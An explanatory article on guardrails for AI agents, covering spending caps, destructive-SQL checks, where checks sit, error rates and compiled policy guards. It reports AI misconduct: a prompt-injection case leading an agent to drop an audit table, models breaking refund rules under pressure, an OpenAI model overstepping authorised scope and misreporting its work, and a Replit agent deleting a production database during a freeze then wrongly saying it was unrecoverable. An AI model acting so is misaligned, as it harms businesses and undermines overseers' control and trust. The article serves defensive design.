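# Spending caps and destructive-SQL checks as guardrails on AI agents

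## Tool calls, and the places where a rule can stop one

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that it can call in order to act, so it can issue a refund as well as explain the refund policy. Companies that give agents access to payment accounts and databases usually add guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's own reasoning that can allow, block or hold an action. Two common guardrails are fixed rules in ordinary code. A spending cap blocks or holds a payment when an amount or a running total passes a set limit. SQL is the language programs use to query and change most databases, and a destructive-SQL check looks for statements that remove or overwrite data in a way that is hard to undo, such as `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and everything in it, or a `DELETE` that covers every row.

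### From a sentence to a refund

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that the headphones in order 118 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's software passes her message to the model, along with a prompt that describes the agent's job and lists its tools. The model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. Some of that text takes the form of a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the tool should use. The agent would probably begin with `get_order(order=118)`. The software runs the lookup and returns the result: one pair of headphones, $80, on a Visa card. The model then emits `refund(order=118, amount=80)`. The software passes this to the payment provider, which moves $80 from the shop's balance to the customer's card. Another call might change the order's row in the database to "refunded". The model receives the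 results and writes the customer a reply.

A tool call can contain very little information. The Amazon Web Services tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* defines a tool called `process_refund` whose only required argument is a whole number of dollars. A call to it contains the tool's name and the amount, but not the reason for the refund. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) defines a tool call more broadly, as the tool's name, its arguments, a budget, some metadata, and a context that can include earlier calls. A check can only use the information it receives, so the choice of definition limits which rules are possible.

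### Three places for a check

A rule, such as a $100 limit on each refund, can act on the customer's words, on the tool call, or in the system that carries out the action.

A rule applied to the request can check only the customer's message. The message about order 118 contains no amount; the agent found the $80 figure when it looked up the order. A search for large numbers would let this message through, but would stop a customer who mentions that she spent $900 at the shop last year. Checks on the request are useful for blocking disallowed requests before the main model runs, which avoids the cost of running it, and OpenAI's guide for developers, *Guardrails and human review*, recommends them for this purpose. But an agent can also take a harmful action that has nothing to do with the request, and a check on the request would miss it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example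 of an agent with the task "summarize customer feedback". An attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection, and the model responds with a database call that reads the table of users and then runs `DROP TABLE audit_log`.

A tool call puts the amount in a named field, so comparing it with a limit is simple. The AWS tutorial uses one short rule that permits `process_refund` when the amount is below $1,000. A call for $500 passes and a call for $2,000 fails, whatever the customer wrote. The rule runs in a gateway between the agent and the tool, so the people responsible for it don't need to touch the agent's code. AWS released this service for general use in March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

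Such a rule is also narrow, because the only facts about a call that AWS makes available to it are the tool's input parameters. It cannot look up whether order 118 cost $80 or $8, or whether the agent refunded it an hour ago. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a broader check for customer-service agents, in which a small program reads the proposed arguments and every earlier tool result in the conversation. Rules differ in how much information they need. When *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied enforced rules to a customer-service benchmark, the airline rules drew on the conversation, such as a customer's reason for cancelling, while the retail rules drew on the state of the system, such as an order's original payment method.

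The payment provider and the database are the last places where a rule can stop a tool call, and they hold records that the agent's software may lack. The provider has the original charge and any earlier refunds, while the database has the tables and each account's permissions on them. If the agent's database account has no permission to drop tables, `DROP TABLE` fails, whichever program sent it.

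A check on tool calls covers only the calls that pass through it. Yuan and colleagues' system intercepts calls inside the agent's own client software, and they state that it does not cover calls that reach a tool or service by another route. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a similar limit in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A rule that denies access to a file stops the agent's file-reading tool and familiar commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Stopping the script requires a sandbox, a restriction that the operating system imposes on every process. By the same reasoning, a cap on the `refund` tool does not restrict what an agent can do with a password to the payment account.

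The payment provider cannot see the conversation, so an $80 refund on order 118 is the same transaction to it whether the headphones arrived broken or the customer invented the story. OpenAI advises developers to "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect". For agents that do security work, it also advises enforcing independent limits on files, networks and identities.

### Allow, block, hold, alter

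Sigdel and Baral give a check four possible outcomes: it can allow the call, block it, hold it for a person's approval, or alter it and then run it. If the check allows the call, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model.

A block can end the agent's work or redirect it. OpenAI lets a check on a tool either reject the call with a message, after which the agent continues, or raise an error. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives a retail example of a block that lets the agent continue. A customer returning an order paid for with a gift card wants the refund on her Mastercard. The agent submits the return with the Mastercard as the destination. The check compares this with the order's payment history, drops the call before anything changes, and sends the reason back to the model. The agent explains the rule, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the agent resubmits the return with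 the new destination. The $989.70 refund then goes through. If the check had ended the episode instead, the customer would have received no refund. A block on a legitimate request can therefore add one message or make the whole task fail, and a count of blocks does not distinguish the two.

Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes hooks, pieces of the developer's own code that run at set moments, including just before a tool call. When a hook denies a call, it can include an explanation so that the model avoids trying the same thing again.

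A hold suspends the action until somebody decides. In OpenAI's version, when the agent proposes to cancel order 123, for example, the software records an interruption instead of cancelling and gives the application a saved state of the run. Once a person approves or rejects the action, possibly much later, the same run resumes from that state. Yuan and colleagues' system keeps the agent waiting instead. It checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes, and in the meantime no tool runs and the model does nothing further. Both designs delay the customer, even when the action is approved.

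The least familiar outcome is altering the call. One of Anthropic's examples changes the destination of every file the agent saves, so that the file goes into a restricted folder. The tool's result then names that folder. A refund check could similarly reduce a $140 refund to $100. The result would have to show $100, or the agent might tell the customer to expect $140.

The AWS gateway and Claude Code also differ in how they handle a call that no rule covers. Under the AWS rules, the gateway refuses anything that no rule permits. In Claude Code, as Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains, a hook that returns no decision leaves the call to the ordinary permission settings, which may let it run. The AWS gateway therefore blocks a tool that the rule writers forgot, while Claude Code may run it unguarded.

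### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a guardrail

The easiest way to limit refunds is to write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's prompt. The instruction becomes part of the model's input and makes a call for a $140 refund less likely. If the model makes that call anyway, nothing checks the amount against the limit, and the refund goes out. Anthropic makes the same distinction, saying that instructions shape what Claude tries to do, while permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

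Models sometimes break rules they have been given, even when no one is attacking them. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) reports that agents handling business tasks with an explicit rulebook failed to follow some of the rules. One approved scattered vacation days although the policy required consecutive ones. Pressure from a customer makes the problem worse. In a test in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt said that a refund must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account and threatened to complain, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model, broke the rule. When the researchers enforced the same rule as a condition on the tool call, with access to the order's record, the agent refused the PayPal refund and passed the case to a human.

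*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how six models responded to an instruction to verify that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Most of the test requests were written to talk the model out of its rules. The instruction helped every model, but even with it, the share of runs free of forbidden calls ranged from 38% for the worst model to 95% for the best. The models date from around the start of 2026 and the requests were hostile, so these figures are a poor guide to an ordinary day at a shop, but they show that an instruction changes the likelihood of forbidden calls by an amount that varies greatly from model to model.

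In the same experiment, Cartagena and Teixeira switched on enforcement. The software blocked the forbidden calls, but the models attempted them about as often as before (the test could have missed a drop of less than roughly ten percentage points). In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a manipulation attempt in its written reasoning but still tried to read four production passwords and keys, saying it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The access controls in that run blocked the reads, which would otherwise have succeeded.

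A model's refusal in chat is also poor evidence of what it will do with tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that some refused an unsafe request in text but carried it out when they had tools. In the worst cases, this happened with as many as 66% of the requests refused in chat.

Instructing the model is still worthwhile, since a model that attempts fewer bad calls triggers fewer blocks. Enforcement guarantees only that the software applies the rule as written. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its example rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

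### Counting the errors

That refused $500 refund is a false positive, a legitimate action that the guardrail stops. A false negative is a harmful action that it lets through. Whether an action is legitimate or harmful depends on what the business wanted, independently of the rule. The counts below come from an invented example in which a guardrail examines 1,000 refund calls, 20 of them harmful.

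| | Harmful calls | Legitimate calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked or held | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Let through | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that the guardrail stops, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful calls that it lets through, 2 out of 20, or 10%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of stopped calls that are harmful, 18 out of 67, or about 27%.

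Precision depends on how rare harm is, and this catches people out. Write *h* for the share of calls that are harmful, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate. Then

precision = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

If only 2 calls in 1,000 are harmful instead of 20, and the guardrail is as good as before, precision falls to about 3.5%. A reviewer would have to check about 28 held refunds to find one bad one. Sigdel and Baral found a milder form of this problem in a detector for passwords and keys in tool outputs. Its recall was 0.875 and its precision was near 0.165, so about five alarms in six were false.

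Published rates also differ in what they measure. Sigdel and Baral count only denied calls in their false block rate and record approvals separately, whereas the error rates in the table above also include legitimate calls that were held. Some studies count calls and others count whole runs, which can produce very different rates. If each call independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run of ten legitimate calls has about a 40% chance of at least one.

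### Three views of where the limit belongs

People who build agents disagree about which check to rely on most. Some favor fixed rules at the tool call, where ordinary code compares an amount with a cap or examines a SQL statement. Others favor a model judge, a second language model that reads the proposed action in context, much as a classifier model reviews actions in the user's place in the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code. A third group favors limits inside the database and the payment system, following the principle of least privilege, under which the agent's account gets only the permissions its task needs. Much of the disagreement is about how often fixed rules make errors, whether tuning can reduce those errors to an acceptable level, and what happens when someone rewords a request or attacks the rule.

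## The case for fixed spending caps

People who favor fixed rules at the tool call usually start from the worst case. If a shop's software refuses any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000, the agent can lose the shop at most $1,000 a day through that tool. The limit is the same whether the cause is a fraudulent customer, a planted instruction, a bug or a model that misread the policy, so nobody has to predict which it will be. The guarantee depends on every refund passing through the check, and on the software counting correctly, which is harder than it looks.

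Proponents also argue that a customer can't get around a fixed cap by persuading the agent, because the cap checks only the amount. The agent may believe her when she says that she is the owner's sister or that this is an emergency, but a cap of 100 still blocks a refund of 140. She might still talk the agent into a smaller refund or a different action, which the cap would not prevent.

A fixed rule also gives the same call the same answer every time, whereas a model may answer differently if asked twice. Sigdel and Baral make this a design principle of their permission layer, where identical inputs under the same policy produce identical decisions. With a daily limit, the inputs include the running total, so an $80 refund can pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and anyone with the log can work out why.

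Finally, people can read and audit the rules. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses policies for retail, airline and telecom agents as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs. A reviewer could read all of that in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. Microsoft gives a related reason for keeping models out of enforcement in TokenOps, its system for limiting what agents spend on model calls. It argues that the thing being controlled shouldn't decide whether to stop itself.

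### The GPT-6.1 Astra case

Limits outside the model matter more if the model's own restraint is unreliable. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes turned to external tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

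Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what she called "model laziness". A refund agent with the same persistence could look for another way to pay a customer after the first attempt fails.

Changing the model behind an agent may make the agent more or less restrained, but a $100 spending limit in the gateway stays the same. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope, as Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In its safety report on that model, which the blogger thezvi quotes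 in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it is level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

The reported failures are good evidence for putting some limit outside the agent, but weaker evidence for spending caps in particular. The failures involved permission and outside tools, and a cap on refunds would not stop an agent from using a service it should leave alone.

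### Writing a cap

The Python function below combines five common kinds of cap for the shop's refund tool. Amounts are in dollars, `order` is the order's record in the shop's database, and `today` holds the day's refunds so far.

```python
def check_refund(amount, order, today):
    if amount > order.value:         return "block"  # more than the order cost
    if amount > 200:                 return "block"  # limit per refund
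    if today.count >= 20:            return "block"  # refunds per day
    if today.total + amount > 1000:  return "block"  # dollars per day
    if amount > 100:                 return "hold"   # a person decides
    return "allow"
```

On a day with few refunds, the $80 refund for order 118 passes every line. A $90 refund on the same order fails at the first line, because the headphones cost $80. A $140 refund on a $150 order reaches the fifth line and is held for a person to review, and a $250 refund fails whatever the order cost. The hold comes last so that nobody reviews a refund that the software would reject anyway.

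A limit per refund does little by itself, since 500 refunds of $50 come to $25,000. A daily limit on the total prevents this, and a daily limit on the number of refunds stops a long run of small ones. The sample rules in PolicyLayer's *How to Safely Run AI Agents With Tool Access in Production* allow $50 per refund, $500 per day and 20 refunds per day. The limit of 20 only matters when the average refund is below $25, because larger refunds reach the $500 total first. In PolicyLayer's rule files, the limit per refund consists of a path (`args.amount`), an operator (`lte`, for "less than or equal to") and a value (`5000`, in cents). A finance manager could check this rule after a minute's explanation.

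A count can also apply to a shorter period. The sample code in Arcjet's *How do I prevent an AI agent from taking irreversible actions?* uses a token bucket, a counter that starts with five tokens, loses one for each refund and regains five per hour. A user who starts with a full bucket could get about ten refunds in the first hour, which may surprise someone who reads the setting as "five per hour".

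The line that compares the refund with the order is the most useful of the five, because an $80 refund is right for $80 headphones and wrong for an $8 cable, and no single number separates the two. It is also the most demanding. The order's value has to come from the shop's records, since an agent that supplied the value itself could supply the wrong one. Even then, the line as written would allow two refunds of $80 on order 118. A better version subtracts what the shop has already refunded:

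```python
if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:  return "block"
```

For a refund held for review, Arcjet's sample code stores the approved amount in a record on the server and pays that amount. If the software instead took the amount from the agent's next call, the agent could get approval for $140 and then submit $900. The approval also can't be a `confirm: true` argument in the tool call, because the model can fill that in itself. The software should check the daily total again when it pays, since other refunds may have used up the daily limit while the reviewer was deciding.

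Sigdel and Baral tested how much such limits add to simpler checks. In 225 runs at five levels of strictness, they replayed scripted tool calls, some of them unsafe. Checking that each field had the right type blocked none of the unsafe calls, even with lists of permitted and forbidden tools added. Limits on arguments, together with budgets for calls and costs, blocked about 60%, but the share of tasks that finished successfully fell from 36% to 13%. That drop probably overstates the effect on an agent that can revise its plan, because no model was there to try something else after a refusal. The test covered file, shell and web tools, not refunds.

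### Units, signs, missing amounts and retries

The function above has several faults that a casual test would not reveal, including one involving the unit of money. The refund tool in the AWS tutorial takes whole dollars, while many payment services count in cents. In PolicyLayer's *Why Your Agent Shouldn't Know Its Own Spending Limits*, a value of 500 means £500, but in PolicyLayer's sample refund rules, 5000 means $50. If somebody copied the refund rule to a tool that takes whole dollars, it would allow refunds of up to $5,000. The £500 rule, copied to a tool that counts pence, would block every charge above £5. Neither mistake produces an error message. Putting the unit in the field's name, as Arcjet does with `amountCents`, makes the mismatch easier to notice. Using whole cents also avoids the rounding errors of decimal arithmetic on computers, where 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above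 0.3 and a total that exactly meets its limit can appear to exceed it.

Currency causes a similar problem. If amounts are recorded in each currency's smallest unit, 5000 can mean $50, £50 or ¥5,000, since the yen has no smaller unit in use, and a running total that adds the three together is meaningless. The simplest solution is to accept one currency. *PROBE* (2026), which trains and tests agents in a simulated flight-booking service, includes a dollars-only policy. A shop that accepts several currencies needs a cap for each, or has to convert every amount at a known rate before comparing it with the cap.

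A negative amount will pass any cap that sets only an upper limit. If the agent submits a refund of −$500 and the software adds it to the day's total, the total falls by $500 and the agent can refund $500 more. The payment provider will probably reject the negative refund, but the agent can still refund the extra $500 if the software updated the total first and never corrects it.

A missing amount can be worse. Stripe, a large payment company, refunds the whole charge when a request leaves the amount out, so a call with no number in it may be the most expensive call of the day. The outcome depends on how the rule is phrased and on how the software treats an absent field. A rule that blocks amounts above $500 may have nothing to compare, and so let the call through. A rule that allows a call only if the amount is present and no more than $500 will stop it. PolicyLayer's syntax includes an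 `exists` test for this purpose. Two extra lines at the top of the function, with all the limits rewritten in cents, deal with most of these faults:

```python
if type(amount) is not int or amount <= 0:  return "block"  # whole cents only
if currency != "usd":                       return "block"
```

The check can also fail. Arcjet's service returns "allow" when it cannot finish evaluating a call, but the company's sample code blocks refunds in that case.

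Retries need a different remedy because each call may be valid on its own. Suppose the provider sends an $80 refund but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The shop's software treats this as a failure and tries again, so the customer receives $160. The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the software attaches to a payment request. If a second request has the same key, the provider returns the original result and sends no more money. Arcjet builds the key from the approval record, so a reviewer's double click or a server restart still leads to only one refund.

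The idempotency key has to identify the refund rather than the attempt, so generating a new random key for each try would not prevent duplicate refunds. A key built from the order number and the amount also fails, because a customer owed two separate $20 refunds on one order would receive only the first. The running total should use the same key, or it will count a retried refund twice and block legitimate refunds later in the day.

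### Two charges at the same moment

Even a check that correctly compares spending with the cap can fail when an agent, or several copies of it, makes calls at the same time. Suppose the daily cap is $1,000, the shop has already spent $900, and two $80 charges arrive together. If the check runs on both charges before either is recorded, it approves both, and the total reaches $1,060.

| Step | Charge A | Charge B | Money spent |
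|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the total: $900 | | $900 |
| 2 | | Reads the total: $900 | $900 |
| 3 | $900 + $80 = $980, passes | | $900 |
| 4 | | $900 + $80 = $980, passes | $900 |
| 5 | Pays $80 | | $980 |
| 6 | | Pays $80 | $1,060 |

Both checks calculated correctly, but the second used a total that was about to change. If each process saves the total it calculated, the database will show $980 after $1,060 has been spent, so another $20 charge will still pass.

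The remedy is to reserve the money before making the charge, with the comparison and the reservation in a single step. A database can do this in one statement:

```sql
UPDATE daily_budget
SET    committed = committed + 80
WHERE  day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND  committed + 80 <= 1000;
```

The database lets only one statement at a time change a row. Charge A's statement raises the committed amount from $900 to $980. Charge B's statement waits, then reads $980 instead of $900, and changes nothing because adding $80 would bring the total to $1,060, above the cap. The software detects that no row changed and refuses charge B before any money moves.

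If charge A then fails, the software has to release the $80 it reserved. If the outcome is unknown, for example after a lost connection, the reservation should stay until the provider confirms what happened. Reserving money this way makes the cap slightly too strict, since charge B is refused even though it would have fitted if charge A had failed a second earlier. The shop accepts an occasional unnecessary refusal to keep the total under $1,000.

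PolicyLayer's newer rule format reserves amounts in this way before it forwards a call. The daily limit in its sample refund rules appears to have a simpler fault, which can occur without simultaneous calls. As written, the rule compares $500 with the total so far, without adding the refund under review. If that total were $499.99, another $50 refund would pass and bring the day's total to $549.99.

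### Totals across an agent's run

The same problem appears when several agents share one job. Microsoft tested TokenOps on two agents running as separate programs, one that searched the web and one that summarised the findings. The two shared a $2 budget for model calls, but each program counted only its own spending, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The setup had passed all its tests before the engineers noticed. They fixed it by recording both agents' spending in one shared ledger. Before each call, the software also calculates the call's maximum cost, and shortens or refuses the call if that exceeds the remaining budget.

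Reading a shared count takes time, so TokenOps by default reads a local copy and updates the shared one just after each call. This is fast but leaves the count briefly out of date. A small overshoot hardly matters for model calls that cost a fraction of a cent, but for refunds it would cause the $1,060 problem again, so a payment cap needs the slower, exact version.

In Microsoft's own test of 27 runs, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014 with these controls, and the number of runs that finished within budget rose from 18 to 26. The controls also switched the agent to cheaper models and broke up loops, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cap alone. Microsoft adds that a cost cap doesn't check whether the agent's answers are correct.

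### Compiling a written policy into guard code

A spending cap is easy to write by hand, but a real refund policy may run to many pages. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at IBM for turning such a document into checks that run before each tool call. The researchers tested it on the airline part of tau-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must help while following a written policy.

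The method works in two stages, both before the agent goes into service. First, a language model reads the policy and links each rule to the tools it concerns. For example, it links the airline's cancellation rules to the `cancel_reservation` tool. These rules allow a cancellation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers need travel insurance. The customer must confirm in every case. The model splits the text into separate rules, sets aside any that a check could not evaluate from the available information, and writes examples of requests that comply with or violate each rule. A human expert can then correct the list.

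In the second stage, a model turns the examples into tests and writes the guard's code to pass them. One test might try to book three passengers when a simulated lookup shows two seats left, and the guard should block the booking. If a test fails, the model sees which one and revises the code, until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. In use, the guard can read the tool call's arguments and the conversation, and can look up records. If it blocks a call, the agent receives a detailed explanation and can change its plan.

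In 22 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. On those tasks, the agent's average success rate rose from 45% to 68.5% when code enforced the policy. The agent attempted each task ten times, and the number of tasks it got right every time rose from 5 to 11. Reminding the model of the policy before each action, without blocking anything, raised that number only to 6. This comparison supports the fixed-rule view fairly directly. But the researchers left out the 28 tasks in which the customer's request was acceptable, where overly strict guards would do the most damage.

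The guards contained errors. The best automatic method for reading the policy found 77% of the relevant passages. Zwerdling and colleagues then wrote 61 tests by hand. Guards from the best code generator passed 82% of them on average when a person had prepared the list of rules, and 75% when the whole process was automatic. For the worst tool, the pass rate was 54%. The guards failed more often by blocking legitimate requests than by allowing forbidden ones, which the researchers attribute to invented code that stopped the guard from finishing. The models they used date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably write better code. The method also cannot catch an agent that fails to act, such as one that refuses a cancellation the customer is entitled to.

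In *LEANGUARD*, a later paper, a model drafts the rules, but people still review and correct them before the test begins. Even so, two of the 45 rules are stricter than the policy the agents receive, and *LEANGUARD* counts the calls blocked by those two separately.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) also added compiled rules to the airline tasks, this time in tau²-bench, the benchmark's successor. The success rate on a single attempt rose by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4 to 26), and the share of runs with a wrongful change to the database fell by 19 points. Of the 33 calls the rules blocked, 14 were cancellations the policy did not allow and 8 involved the wrong amount of compensation. Fixed rules were therefore useful here mostly for checking who was entitled to what, and only sometimes for limiting a sum of money.

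Some rules are hard to reduce to a fixed check because they depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) shows for the airline policy. In *PROBE*, fixed code checks 16 of the 20 policies (80%). For the other four, a language model judged compliance during training, including whether the customer had explicitly confirmed and whether the agent had disclosed internal pricing. The researchers built the *PROBE* environment themselves, so the 80% share may not hold for a real company's policy.

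### Whether to tell the agent its limit

Supporters of fixed rules disagree about whether an agent should know its spending limit. PolicyLayer argues that it should not. The company says a model told it may spend £50,000 a day will treat that figure as a budget to use, and a model blocked from charging £600 may try two charges of £300. A customer could also coax the number out of the agent. The refusal message in PolicyLayer's example therefore mentions a policy but no amount. The company sells a gateway that hides limits in this way, and it offers no measurements to support its argument. However, the messages in its sample refund rules do give the agent the limit, which is $50 for a single refund.

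Others give the agent as much explanation as they can. Sigdel and Baral give a reason for every decision and a hint about how to fix the call. IBM's guards return an explanation of which policy the agent violated, but the researchers did not test the guards without explanations, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations. In the earlier gift-card example, such an explanation let the agent complete the return.

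Microsoft's TokenOps goes further and acts before the agent reaches its limit. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and instructs the agent to answer with what it already has. This makes sense for model calls, where the agent can economise, but less so for refunds, because a shop that has almost reached its daily cap still owes a customer the full $80.

Keeping the limit secret probably protects less than PolicyLayer suggests. An agent that can keep trying could find a limit between $0 and $1,000 to the nearest dollar in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. With a refund tool, the successful attempts would also pay out money, so the running total matters more than secrecy, including against an agent that splits a payment. The agent still needs to know what to do next, for the customer's sake. In Arcjet's sample code, the agent learns that the refund needs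 approval before it can run, but not what the threshold is.

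## The case for checking SQL before it runs

In July 2025 an AI coding agent on Replit, a service that writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions, deleted the live production database of an app. The app's developer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion removed data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze on all changes. The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which reproduces The Register's original report.

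Whether a destructive-SQL check would have prevented this depends on which command the agent ran. HatchWorks' *AI Agent Guardrails That Won’t Slow Your Team Down* says it was `DROP DATABASE`, but Lemkin's screenshots suggest a different command. In one, quoted in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent wrote, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". Analytics India Magazine also reports that the agent assumed "the push" would be safe.

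The command contains no SQL. npm, a tool for JavaScript projects, runs whatever the project's settings list under `db:push`. By convention, this is a program that makes the database match the tables described in the app's code. Drizzle, a widely used program of this kind, compares the two, then generates and runs the SQL. If the code no longer mentions a table, that SQL may drop the table. The agent named the script in its message but not the program it runs, so it is unknown whether Lemkin's project used Drizzle.

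The message is also weak evidence because the same agent was wrong about restoring the data. The agent said that the database already looked empty before the push, which leaves some doubt about when the data disappeared. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that the agent had deleted data from the production database, as NDTV reports, and he promised an investigation.

If the agent's account is right, it wrote no SQL, so a check on the SQL it wrote would have missed the deletion. A search of its shell commands for `DROP` or `DELETE` would also have found nothing. A check between the database and every program that connects to it would have received the generated statements and might have stopped them. The case mostly shows that the position of the check matters, although people often cite it as an argument for SQL checks. The statements that agents write themselves are a better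 argument for those checks.

### What the statements do

A database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each thing it records, such as an order. `SELECT` reads rows, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes values in them and `DELETE` removes them. A `WHERE` clause restricts a statement to the rows that meet a condition, so `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 118` removes one order, while `DELETE FROM orders` removes all of them. `TRUNCATE` takes no `WHERE` clause and empties a table, and `DROP TABLE` removes the table itself along with its rows.

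The database runs a destructive SQL statement immediately if the account has permission. Unlike a refund call, a SQL statement has no field that a rule can compare with a limit, so a check has to work out the damage from the statement's text or its result.

### SQL injection and destructive SQL

Many security products already detect SQL injection, and it is easy to assume that they cover destructive statements too. SQL injection is an attack in which somebody smuggles part of a command into a place meant for data. Suppose a website looks up a visitor by pasting the name she types into a statement:

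```sql
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...'
```

If someone types `' OR '1'='1` where a SQL statement expects a name, the quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the statement's condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the statement returns every user. An injection detector looks for signs of this trick, such as stray quotation marks, comment symbols and conditions that are always true. The usual prevention is a parameterized query, which sends the statement and the typed value separately, so the database never treats the value as a command.

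Even an excellent injection detector can let an agent's `DROP TABLE customers` through, because the statement has no stray quotation mark, no suspicious condition, and no typed value to send separately. Conversely, a check for destructive SQL would allow the visitor's trick, which exposes every user's record but destroys nothing.

Prompt injection can be confused with SQL injection because their names are similar. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, lists them separately and describes prompt injection attacks that place instructions in database records the model later reads. Those instructions can be plain English and the resulting SQL can be ordinary, as with the `DROP TABLE audit_log` in Yuan and colleagues' example. For SQL injection, the survey recommends parameterized queries, read-only execution and output validation. Of these, only read-only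 execution and output validation would help against a `DROP` that the agent writes itself.

A check for destructive SQL depends only on what a statement would do, not on where it came from. Speakeasy's *Guardrails for your AI usage* (2026), a vendor's product announcement, describes one policy that looks for prompt injection and a separate one that checks the arguments of each tool call. The second policy flags `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and any `DELETE FROM` without a condition, on the grounds that some calls are dangerous "regardless of who makes them". Speakeasy concedes that today's models usually refuse a blunt request to drop a table, and it gives no error rates for either policy.

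### Searching the text

The simplest check searches each SQL statement for certain keywords. The version below blocks any statement that contains "drop" or "truncate", and any that contains "delete" or "update" without "where".

```python
def keyword_check(sql):
    text = sql.lower()
    if "drop" in text or "truncate" in text:
        return "block"
    if ("delete" in text or "update" in text) and "where" not in text:
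        return "block"
    return "allow"
```

This stops the plainest disasters. It also stops `SELECT updated_at FROM orders`, a harmless question about when orders last changed, because "updated_at" contains "update". Searching for whole words would fix that case. Regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, make this easy:

```python
import re

DANGER = re.compile(
    r"\bdrop\s+table\b"
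    r"|\btruncate\b"
    r"|\b(delete\s+from|update)\b(?!.*\bwhere\b)",
    re.IGNORECASE | re.DOTALL)
```

Here `\b` marks the edge of a word and `\s+` matches one or more spaces or line breaks. The last line matches "delete from" or "update" only if "where" doesn't appear later. The pattern doesn't match `updated_at` or a table called `drop_shipments`, because an underscore doesn't count as the edge of a word.

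It still can't tell a command from a quotation. A customer's note that begins "Delete from my order" matches the pattern when the agent saves it to the database. The opposite mistake is more dangerous:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET note = 'ask where to deliver'
```

This statement overwrites every customer's note, but both the keyword search and the regular expression allow it because the quoted text contains "where". This can happen without an attacker. A developer could extend the expression to skip quoted text and comments, but each addition makes it harder to read and test, and the developer ends up writing a parser by hand.

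### Reading the parse tree

A parser divides a statement into its grammatical parts and arranges them as a tree, as the database does before running it. These are simplified trees for a customer's note and for a routine cleanup of expired login sessions:

```
Insert                                     Delete
├─ table: notes                            ├─ table: sessions
└─ values: 42, 'Delete from my order…'     └─ where: expires_at < now()
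```

In the tree on the left, "Delete" is part of a text value, and the command is `Insert`. A check on the tree can ask whether the statement contains a delete command, and whether that command has a condition of its own. The function below uses SQLGlot, an open-source parser for Python:

```python
import sqlglot
from sqlglot import exp

def tree_check(sql):
    for statement in sqlglot.parse(sql, read="postgres"):
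        if statement is None or isinstance(statement, exp.Command):
            return "block"                      # not fully understood
        if statement.find(exp.Drop, exp.TruncateTable):
            return "block"
        for change in statement.find_all(exp.Delete, exp.Update):
            if change.args.get("where") is None:
                return "block"
    return "allow"
```

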